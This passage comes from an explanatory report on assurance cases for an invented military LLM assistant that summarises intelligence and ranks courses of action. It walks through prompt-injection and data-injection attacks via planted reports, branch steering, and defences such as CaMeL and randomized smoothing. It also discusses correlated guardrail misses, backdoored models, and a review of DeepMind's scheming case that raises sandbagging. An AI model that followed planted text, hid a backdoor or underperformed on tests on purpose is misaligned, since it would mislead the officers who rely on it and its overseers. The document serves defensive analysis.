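These certificates measure an attack by the number of characters or tokens it changes or adds. That suits a jailbreak, where the attacker adds text to a fixed forbidden request, but not an attack on the invented headquarters assistant. There the enemy writes the whole planted report, so there is no genuine original against which to count changes.

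A guarantee based on counting edits can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the earlier example, the patrol reported that engineers had not inspected a bridge since the flood. Deleting "not" changes only one word but reverses the meaning, so a good assistant should respond to it. An assistant certified to give the same ranking when any single word is changed would have to ignore that reversal.

Voting is also harder to use on free text than on labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", because ten summaries of the same reports will probably have ten different wordings and no majority. The assistant's ranking is easier to certify because three courses of action have only six possible orders.

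### Isolation by design

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a leading example of a guarantee by design. It assumes that hostile text can fool any model that reads it, and so restricts what a fooled model can do. Suppose that the invented assistant could also send messages, and that an officer asks it to summarise the day's reports on river crossings and send the result to the planning cell. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

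1. A planning model reads the officer's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the reports, has them summarised and sends the result to the planning cell.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line calls for reading the reports, a second model does so. This "quarantined" model has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter stores the text under a name such as "summary", and the planning model can use the name but never sees the contents.
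4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks it against rules before every action. One rule might forbid sending anything derived from a classified report outside the headquarters.

A planted report containing the instruction "forward this to the following address" cannot change the recipient, because the program set the recipient before any model read the report. An engineer can confirm this by inspecting the interpreter, without guessing which wording an enemy might try. The guarantee depends on the officer's request being trustworthy. If the officer pastes a paragraph from a news site into the request, the planning model reads text that an enemy could have written.

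*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) places CaMeL among six patterns that share the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do. The last column of this table applies the patterns to the invented headquarters.

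| Pattern | How it works | What a planted report can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, but the model cannot write a summary |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its actions before reading outside text | Distort the summary |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no, for another program to combine | Falsify its own entry |
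| Dual LLM | A planning model directs a second model that reads outside text without tools | Distort whatever the second model returns |
| Code then execute (CaMeL) | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Distort the summary |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Distort the summary, since the pattern is aimed at hostile requests |

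### What isolation costs in completed tasks

Independent teams have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks that include text planted to divert them. According to *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, stopped every attack but completed only 30 per cent of tasks when nobody was attacking. Without a defence, the same model completed 64 per cent, and 31 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result for CaMeL, with no successful attacks in 629 attacked runs and 29 of 97 ordinary tasks completed. Both teams were promoting rival systems and had no incentive to tune CaMeL. Even so, a headquarters should expect CaMeL to make a model a good deal less useful, especially on tasks where the next step depends on what a document turns out to contain.

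The absence of successful attacks should also be interpreted carefully, because most of these attacks are meant to make the agent take an action, which the design prevents. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) covers attacks that instead corrupt the data the agent sees. The planted text imitates the punctuation that separates fields in a record, so the model mistakes part of the text for a trusted field. These attacks succeeded 23.1 per cent of the time against CaMeL and 40.7 per cent against a plan-then-execute defence.

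A planted report might imitate the line that holds the source's grade, and a rumour from an unknown website could then reach the officer marked as coming from a reliable source. The headquarters can prevent this particular trick by having ordinary software copy the grade from the feed's records and print it beside the summary, so that no model handles the grade.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it must plan in advance for everything that might appear there. These plans averaged 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The system retained up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026)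 describes a later system that merges five candidate plans into one. Allowed up to five attempts at each of 86 tasks, it completed 36, while Foerster and colleagues' system completed 22.

Foerster and colleagues also explain that separating the two models provides control flow integrity but not data flow security. Control flow integrity means that outside text cannot change which actions run, in what order or under what conditions. Data flow security means that outside text cannot manipulate the values those actions use, or the values that decide between branches. In an attack they call branch steering, the agent clicks on a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement because its plan already contained a step for dismissing cookie notices. CaMeL's rules can block some misuse of data, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because a rule about "click" is of little use when the effect depends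 on what is under the pointer.

### When the summary is the product

Something much like branch steering can happen at the headquarters. A sensible plan for ranking the courses of action would check whether the bridge is usable and, if it isn't, lower the rank of any course that needs it. When the enemy publishes the false story that the bridge has collapsed, the better course drops in the ranking even though the assistant has followed its plan and broken no rule.

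Isolation helps most when the damage comes from an agent's actions, such as sending a file or deleting a record. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant told to email the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a recipient, but it can change the body of the email. That is a residual risk for most office software but the main risk for the headquarters assistant, because the officer acts on the text itself. If a report is false, a faithful summary of it will also be false, however the models are arranged.

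The invented headquarters should still adopt the design, because it could then show by inspection instead of tests that no open-source report can cause the assistant to send, delete or store anything. Planted text could then no longer extract secrets by making the assistant send messages. The design would do much less to support the claim that no more than 7 in 1,000 planted reports change the ranking. Separating the reports would stop an instruction in one from suppressing the rest, but a false statement would still count as evidence, so this claim would still need adversarial tests.

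### Partial remedies for false content

Some measures make false content easier to contain or notice, but none can establish that a report is true. Their value depends on how much they rely on ordinary software rather than on models, since an enemy can try to fool any model they use.

The most basic measure is a provenance label, which records where a statement came from, when it arrived and how intelligence staff graded its source. Software should attach the label when the report enters the system and keep it attached through to the screen. An officer who sees "Bridge collapsed (one news site, ungraded, 06:40)" has a reason to wait before acting on it. Map-reduce makes labels easier to preserve. A separate, isolated model reads each report and fills in a form with fields for the place, the time and the state of the bridge, and software then joins each form to its label. A hostile report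 can falsify only its own form. But the form leaves out anything it has no field for, which might include a detail such as "not inspected since the flood".

Citations let the officer check a sentence in the summary against the report it cites, but a planted report will match the false summary it produced. A model may also cite a report that does not support its sentence. If the system requires a short quotation with each citation, software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the report, but not that they support the sentence or that the model hasn't left out a caveat in the next line.

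Figures and positions are easier to check automatically. A program can search the cited reports for every number, date and grid reference in the summary, which would catch a grid reference the model made up. It can also flag a position outside the area of operations, or a unit that appears to have moved 200 kilometres in an hour. It would not catch a correct figure attached to the wrong unit, or a believable false figure that the enemy supplied.

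Agreement among sources is the only one of these measures that bears directly on whether a statement is true, and it can support something close to a proof. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest combining the results from separate documents with a method that tolerates tampering with individual ones. Randomized smoothing can do this if it is applied to whole reports instead of pixels. For example, a program could repeatedly draw 50 of the day's 500 reports at random, have the model rank the courses of action from each draw, and recommend the one that ranks first most often.

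If the enemy wrote five of the 500 reports, as the threat model allows, about 59 per cent of the possible draws contain none of them, so the planted reports can affect at most 41 per cent. A course that comes first in more than about 91 per cent of possible draws would therefore keep its majority whatever those five reports contained. This limit depends on the number of reports planted rather than the number of words changed, so it holds even if a report's meaning changes completely.

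The method's drawback is that it treats a lone true report the same way as a lone false one. If a single patrol finds the bridge down, its report appears in only a tenth of the draws, and the other draws outvote those. The headquarters could include every patrol report in every draw and sample only the open-source material, but the guarantee would then depend on the patrol reports being honest. The guarantee would also fail if the enemy published one story in forty wordings, because nearly every draw would contain at least one of them. Software would have to group reports with a common origin before counting them, and an enemy who controls several apparently unrelated sites will try to prevent that.

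### What DARPA lists as unsolved

In June 2026 the Pentagon's research agency published a guide for university teams that want to work on such problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* is a joint programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST. Its agenda draws on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. It names five open challenges in adversarial robustness:

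- Models need to withstand poisoned training data. DARPA considers it probably intractable to guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, so it asks for ways to limit how much any suspect portion can influence a model.
- Interactive systems need defences that adjust to an opponent who keeps probing them, including an AI system that launches thousands of probes a second.
- Groups of AI agents need protocols that still work after an enemy has taken over some of the members.
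- Systems that learn continuously from new data need to tell a real change in the world from material an enemy has planted, and to unlearn the latter without complete retraining.
- Officials need benchmarks credible enough to support certification and deployment decisions.

The guide also treats provably secure isolation as unfinished work. Its section on AI control calls for sandboxes that limit an agent's actions and the flow of information between classification levels, and it warns that checking every action before it happens may be too slow. Its section on provenance covers the origin of models, code and training data, but not of the documents a model reads. None of the five robustness challenges directly addresses the headquarters' main problem, which is keeping a summary reliable when an enemy has written some of its sources.

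## How much confidence does the finished argument justify?

Tests and design guarantees both leave some doubt about a claim. Small doubts about the parts of an argument can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion, and the risk owner has to accept or reject the argument as a whole.

### How doubts about the claims add up

Suppose reviewers are 95 per cent confident in each of the six sub-claims in the case for the invented headquarters assistant. The top goal holds only if all six are true. In the worst case, no two sub-claims are ever false together, so the six 5 per cent doubts add up to 30 per cent and confidence in the top goal is 70 per cent. If the sub-claims are independent, it is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent.

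Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) call these calculations the sum of doubts and the product method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They list independence among the assumptions of both, but the sum of doubts doesn't need it. Its 70 per cent is a lower limit however the claims are related. For example, a strict input filter might make the officer less alert, so that one claim is more likely to fail when another holds. The 70 per cent is therefore the safer figure for the headquarters.

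The reviewers must also believe that the six claims together are enough. If they are 95 per cent confident of that too, the two figures fall to 65 and 70 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a seven-component fragment of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The fragment supported a claim that a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. With their illustrative confidence levels for the components, the product method gave 20 per cent confidence in the claim and the sum of doubts gave zero. To reach 95 per cent overall, each component would need about 99.3 per cent. A reviewer judging what an enemy might do would probably struggle to tell 99.3 per cent confidence from 95.

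Both methods also penalise thorough authors, because every extra claim that is in any doubt lowers the total. An author can raise the score by leaving such a claim out. The figures are more useful for finding which doubt matters most than for deciding whether to use the system.

Confidence in the case is separate from the limit stated inside it. The invented top goal puts the monthly chance of a bad decision at no more than one in ten. If the risk owner is 70 per cent confident in that goal and knows nothing about what happens if it is false, the chance could be as high as

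0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37

An official who thought the risk was one in ten may therefore have accepted more than one in three.

### When guardrails miss the same attacks

Multiplying failure rates can also make layered guardrails look far better than they are. Suppose the headquarters installs three filters that each miss 10 per cent of planted reports. If their failures are independent, only 0.1 per cent of planted reports get past all three, and the chance that at least one of the enemy's 150 monthly reports gets through is about 14 per cent. If the filters all miss the same reports, 10 per cent get through, or about 15 a month. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an illustration in which layers reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion, but only if they fail independently.

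For two filters that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that both miss:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each filter misses alone, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent together miss 1 per cent if ρ is zero and 4.6 per cent if it is 0.4.

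A correlation of that size is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested guardrails on 560 actions that an AI agent should not take. Two LLMs acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2 per cent did. Pairing one of the judges with a set of 174 fixed text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4 per cent, but the pair missed 1.3 per cent, almost exactly what independence predicts.

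Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise, so a link between judges does not prove that LLMs share blind spots. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32 and 62 per cent of that link, depending on the method.

A filter's score on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to the other filters. When Yang extended the text patterns, they missed 20 per cent fewer actions on their own, but the judges already stopped every extra action the patterns caught. The headquarters should therefore check what a new filter catches that the others miss. It also needs to decide whether a report that a filter refers to the officer counts as a catch or a miss. Yang found that counting these referrals as misses reversed five conclusions.

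Nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to beat the guardrails, but an enemy would look for reports that pass all three filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and now old open model, against attackers who knew the defences. Estimates that combined separate measurements of each safeguard were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to judge. They also implied that the full set would refuse 60 per cent of harmless test requests, when it actually refused 83 per cent.

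Most of the protection came from one safeguard, a model trained to classify harmful text. It cut the success rate of one attack from 74 to 3 per cent, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19 per cent of the time. These rates may not apply to newer systems, but the headquarters can still apply the method and should attack its whole assistant, with all the guardrails in place, using more than one kind of attack.

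### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who set out their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), put the logic of a case before its numbers. The method has roughly four steps:

1. Authors build an argument in which the sub-claims, if true, would be enough to establish the claim above them. They state separately why this is so.
2. The authors and outside critics search for defeaters. They may also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is not acceptable.
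3. They investigate each defeater. If evidence refutes it, the claim stands. If evidence sustains it, they change the system or the argument.
4. They record any doubt they can neither refute nor remove, and somebody assesses and accepts the risk that goes with it.

A claim attacked by a defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, until the defeater is refuted or someone accepts it as a remaining doubt. A reviewer therefore cannot average one broken branch with five sound ones, though a single confidence score might encourage this. Probabilities are estimated only when the argument is sound, and Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution even then.

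In eliminative argumentation, a related approach, confidence grows as people list and remove reasons for doubt, called defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false even if the evidence is good.

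Its originators proposed a simple score, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. The invented case has seven defeaters, counting the one aimed at its strategy, and the headquarters has resolved only the one about the liaison officer's access to the document store, so the score is 1 out of 7. Adding thirty trivial doubts and answering them all would raise the score to 31 out of 37 without making the assistant any safer, so a count cannot replace a judgement about which doubts matter. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) accept in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* that confidence will often be a matter of judgement, expressed in a word such as "adequate".

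### Two defeaters from the headquarters case

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a template for recording such judgements. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, such as who raised it, what it assumes, how serious it is and what risk remains after the response. Shortened cards for two of the invented defeaters might look like this:

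| Field | The enemy can practise | The model may contain a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it attacks | No more than 7 in 1,000 planted reports change the ranking | The model contains nothing an enemy has planted |
| Reason for doubt | Testers sent each report once | A signature shows only that the file has not changed since signing |
| Investigation | Six specialists spent eight weeks looking for the best attack | Staff checked the supplier's records and repeated the ranking test |
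| Result | Sustained: the best attack worked 6 per cent of the time | Neither refuted nor sustained |
| Response | Keep open-source reports out of the main ranking | Restrict what can reach the model; rehearse ranking by hand |
| Remaining doubt | The officer may give open-source reports too much weight | A trigger may appear in the headquarters' own reports |

The possibility of practice began as an undercutting defeater, because it showed only that the test was too weak to support the claim. The specialists' results turned it into a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false. At a success rate of 6 per cent, the officer would have to notice about 98 per cent of corrupted rankings to bring the monthly risk back within the agreed limit, but officers in the exercise caught 41 of 50, or 82 per cent. More training is unlikely to close that gap, so the headquarters has to change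 the system or persuade the risk owner to accept a higher limit.

The system could rank the courses of action using only the headquarters' own reports, and show separately how open-source reports would alter the ranking. Ordinary software can enforce this separation, so a planted news story could no longer change the main ranking directly. But the officer might still follow the alternative ranking, and the headquarters would react more slowly to true news. The new design would therefore need new evidence about how officers use it.

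The poisoning experiments described earlier showed that a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests, so requiring proof that no backdoor exists would keep the case open indefinitely. Separating the sources would at least stop a news story from triggering a backdoor in the main ranking, but a phrase in a patrol report still could. The risk owner has to accept that possibility explicitly or reject the assistant.

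Assurance 2.0 gives little help with this last step. Barrett and colleagues point out that it calls for a risk assessment of each remaining doubt but apparently provides no method for one. They add that an attack of unknown form is hard to assess. They suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to recover when something goes wrong. The headquarters' drills, in which staff returned to ranking by hand within six hours, would then matter more than any estimate of how likely a backdoor is.

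Gohar and colleagues tested their cards on a drone and a molecular program, but they have not studied how other people use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors record easy doubts and leave out hard ones to make a case look strong.

### What language models can add to the search

Finding defeaters takes time and imagination, so researchers have asked LLMs to help. For *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar, Lutz and their colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a drone's battery. Of the 123 defeaters that human analysts had already recorded, the model fully matched more than half, partly matched over a third, and missed fewer than 15 per cent.

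The model also suggested five useful new defeaters for the drone. One was that repeated evasive manoeuvres, for instance when birds attack, could drain the battery. It was weakest on defeaters that question an unstated assumption, such as the assumption that the collider's protection system is monitoring the right signal. This weakness is serious for a military case because an enemy is likely to look for what the defenders have taken for granted. The collider's case was also public, so it may have been in the model's training data.

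Reviewing a whole case is harder. In *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), four models produced 960 reviews of four cases. A human assessor rated how informative, coherent and useful the reviews were, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 1.95, when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example. Without that help, the models averaged between 2.9 and 3.6.

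All four models invented some problems and overlooked some unfinished claims. Their average grades were similar, but they hardly agreed on individual cases. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Yu and colleagues couldn't check the reviews against a list of the cases' true faults, so the ratings measure how good the reviews seemed to one expert.

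Newer models may well do better than those in either study. A headquarters could reasonably use an LLM to suggest doubts, provided that people investigate them and the model runs on a network cleared to hold a list of the assistant's weaknesses. But it should not treat approval from two LLMs as two independent opinions, because Yang's judges often missed the same things.

### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

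The most serious objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually know what conclusion they are supposed to reach. BAE Systems, which prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, took it for granted that the aircraft was safe. QinetiQ served as independent adviser. The work should have exposed a decades-old fault that allowed leaking fuel to reach a very hot air duct. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave criticised all three organisations and concluded that the exercise had become paperwork. Gohar and Lutz cite the later crash of a Nimrod as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

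Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe instead. Her objection is even stronger for deliberate attacks, because an enemy will look for the part of the argument that nobody wanted to question.

One response is to let the argument's authors make their case and appoint others to attack it. Barrett and colleagues recommend challenges first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the organisation, and then from outside it. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of defence and prosecution partly cancel out. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident.

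The comparison with a trial is helpful but incomplete. In a trial, the judge doesn't work for either side, and the defence can examine the prosecution's evidence. A challenger at the headquarters may have no access to the supplier's training records, and may depend for future work on the command that wants the assistant. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, so giving someone that title provides little protection by itself. Challengers also need access to the evidence, time to examine it and the power to delay approval.

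A record of doubts helps the risk owner see what the authors failed to resolve, but only if it includes the difficult ones. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier for operators to understand, and proportionate to the risk. An assistant that formats briefs, for example, needs a much simpler case than one that ranks courses of action.

These replies reduce the bias without removing it. But giving up assurance cases would not remove it either, because the people who write test reports and issue certificates may also want the system to pass. An assurance case at least gives critics specific claims to challenge.

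### What outside reviewers found in DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) is a detailed example of such criticism. It examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

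The reviewers found the top claim too vague to assess. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A case about outside attackers can be too vague in the same way. The invented headquarters defines what counts as a worse decision and lists its feeds, but it would also have to describe who uses the assistant's ranking after the officer approves it.

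The published hazard analysis had little detail, so the reviewers worked out how the model might cause harm. They cited two accidents to challenge the idea that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. In each case one change passed through a trusted channel and ordinary controls failed. This finding applies directly to military decision support, because an enemy who can tamper with a supplier's update may not need a subtle attack on the model.

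DeepMind also assumed that normal oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, and would constrain an AI similarly. The reviewers found little evidence for this. They noted that an AI can act faster than an employee and produce more than people can check, and that tired or hurried overseers may trust its output too readily. The same problems could undermine the invented claim that the officer notices four in five corrupted rankings, even though an outsider rather than the AI causes the corruption.

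The test results gave moderate support to claims about how Gemini behaved on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to claims about real use. The same limit applies to tests of the headquarters assistant. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test to hide what it can do. Sandbagging is mainly a concern for arguments about misalignment, but a planted backdoor could also stay hidden during tests.

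The review is limited as a verdict on DeepMind. The reviewers had little contact with the company, which may hold unpublished analyses, and they could not establish whether the case had supported a real decision or was only a research exercise. They judged the case by the standards for a decision to deploy. Because Bloomfield took part, the review was also not a neutral trial of Assurance 2.0. But any reader can check the published case for the vague terms and missing evidence the reviewers identified. They gave no overall confidence figure because too many defeaters were still unresolved.

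## What can the operator's oversight add to the argument?

In the invented case, the staff officer notices at least four in five corrupted rankings, which lowers the monthly chance of a bad decision from about 41 per cent to 10. Armed forces often answer doubts about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. In an assurance case, this claim needs evidence like any other. Someone who approves whatever appears on the screen also makes the final decision, so the headquarters has to show that its officers would decide differently when the advice is wrong.

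### What has to be true of the officer

An officer can catch a corrupted ranking only if several conditions hold together. The headquarters could gather evidence for each of them:

| Condition | Evidence for the invented headquarters |
|---|---|
| Time | Logs of how long officers spend on each ranking, on busy days as well as quiet ones |
| Independent information | Records of the original reports, maps and calls an officer used besides the summary |
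| Skill | Results of tests in which some of the rankings were wrong |
| Authority to refuse | A count of rejected rankings, and what happened to the officers who rejected them |
| A useful interface | Trials in which officers found errors by using the sources, grades and doubts shown on the screen |

Whether the officer has enough time is the easiest thing to check. Reading all 500 of the day's reports at a minute each would take more than eight hours. If the summary cites 30 of them and each takes two minutes to compare with the text, the officer needs an hour. If the commander wants the ranking in 20 minutes, the officer can check only ten. Even with a full hour, the officer would not find a report that the assistant had wrongly left out, because the officer would be checking only the ones it cited.

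Authority depends on the organisation as much as on the officer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of American cadets, that standing procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves. Bad decisions would then follow even if no individual was biased.

The TAID Working Group illustrates the interface problem with a fictional drone operator who is about to lose her video link and must decide, with little information, whether to let the drone finish its attack alone. The group recommends giving her an estimate of the drone's chance of success in current conditions, in a form that doesn't overload her, and telling her when she can take back control. The aim is calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves. For the headquarters assistant, a comparable display might show that the ranking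 rests on one ungraded news report and would reverse without it.

### Experiments in which the advice was sometimes wrong

People can follow wrong advice because of automation bias or reject correct advice because of algorithm aversion. Both errors have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because of faults in their automated identification. The opposite error occurred in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

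Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to measure how people respond to advice. Each participant practised on five pictures of aircraft and then classified ten more as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, participants received a suggestion that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

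Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after advice from the algorithm. The figure peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more likely to defer to it than no familiarity at all. But these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants were civilians who got barely half of the practice pictures right, so they had good reason to want help. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used an LLM.

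Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as age and sex, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

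The fact that only 8 per cent switched to a wrong answer does not mean that the cadets caught the other 92 per cent of the wrong advice, because they could be talked out of a right answer only if they had started with one. They had got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, wrong advice would have confirmed an existing mistake about 23 per cent of the time. Adding the 8 per cent who switched, roughly three in ten rounds with wrong advice would have ended in a wrong answer. Similarly, if an officer at the headquarters already believes that the bridge is down, a corrupted summary will look like confirmation.

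Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably overstates how often they refused help because, judging by the totals, the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. This is sensible if the description is true, but it implies that officers will defer more to an assistant that has passed a demanding review. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Strong evidence about the model may therefore weaken the claim about the operator, but the invented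 case multiplies the two as if they were unrelated.

Other military experiments have found little sign of excessive trust. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* reports a 2024 experiment in which Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 short films each. The trainees, acting as gunners, had to decide whether to shoot a person who appeared near friendly troops. Some films carried labels like those of an object-recognition AI, and the researchers had made some of the labels wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions.

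The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. That would protect them from bad advice but also deprive them of good advice. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Most importantly, the trainees could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, while the officer at the headquarters sees only a summary of reports about a bridge.

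The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting aid. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

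For the headquarters, the main limitation is that an operator who is willing to approve a strike may not be able to spot a corrupted recommendation. The abstract describes more thoughtful evaluation of the advice, but extra detail could even be a drawback, because an enemy who writes a false report can supply convincing detail too. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which misplaced trust was more likely when explanations were too simple or too demanding. A headquarters that adds explanations to its screens should test them with wrong rankings as well as right ones.

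The experiments described so far involved image recognition or targeting software. The clearest evidence about LLM advice comes from civilians. In the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let most of them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly, much as a prompt injection might. Compared with the accuracy of people who had no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80 per cent of the time.

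If officers behaved like this, they would catch one corrupted ranking in five instead of four. But officers have training that the participants lacked, and mistakes on a puzzle in an online study have no consequences. On the other hand, the participants had everything they needed to solve the puzzles themselves, whereas the officers have not read the reports. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that LLMs can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a mistaken recommendation. None of these experiments gave military staff a deliberately corrupted summary from an LLM, so the headquarters cannot use their results to estimate how often its officers would catch one.

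### What a catch rate is worth

In the earlier invented example, an enemy who made 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, had about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the officer catches 80 per cent of corrupted rankings, this falls to

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.2)^1,000 ≈ 0.18

This is a large improvement, and few technical measures would achieve as much. But it assumes that the officer is as likely to catch the enemy's attacks as those in the exercise. An enemy who can choose will prefer corruptions that look plausible. If the officer catches only 20 per cent of those, the chance is

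1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.8)^1,000 ≈ 0.55

The officer then removes only about 8 percentage points of the original risk.

The overall catch rate in the exercise could hide a much lower rate for some kinds of attack. Suppose that, of the 50 corrupted rankings, the officers caught 39 of the 40 that contained glaring errors but only two of the ten that merely lacked a caveat. They would have caught 82 per cent overall, but only 20 per cent of the missing caveats, which are the attacks an enemy would choose. In the original case, with its input controls and 150 planted reports, a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 20 per cent raises the monthly chance of a bad decision from 10 to about 34 per cent.

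The exercise was also small. Even if its 50 rankings were typical, the true catch rate could be as low as about 71 per cent at the 95 per cent standard used for the model tests. The monthly chance would then be about 14 per cent, above the risk owner's limit. The earlier correction to the model's own success rate would raise that chance further.

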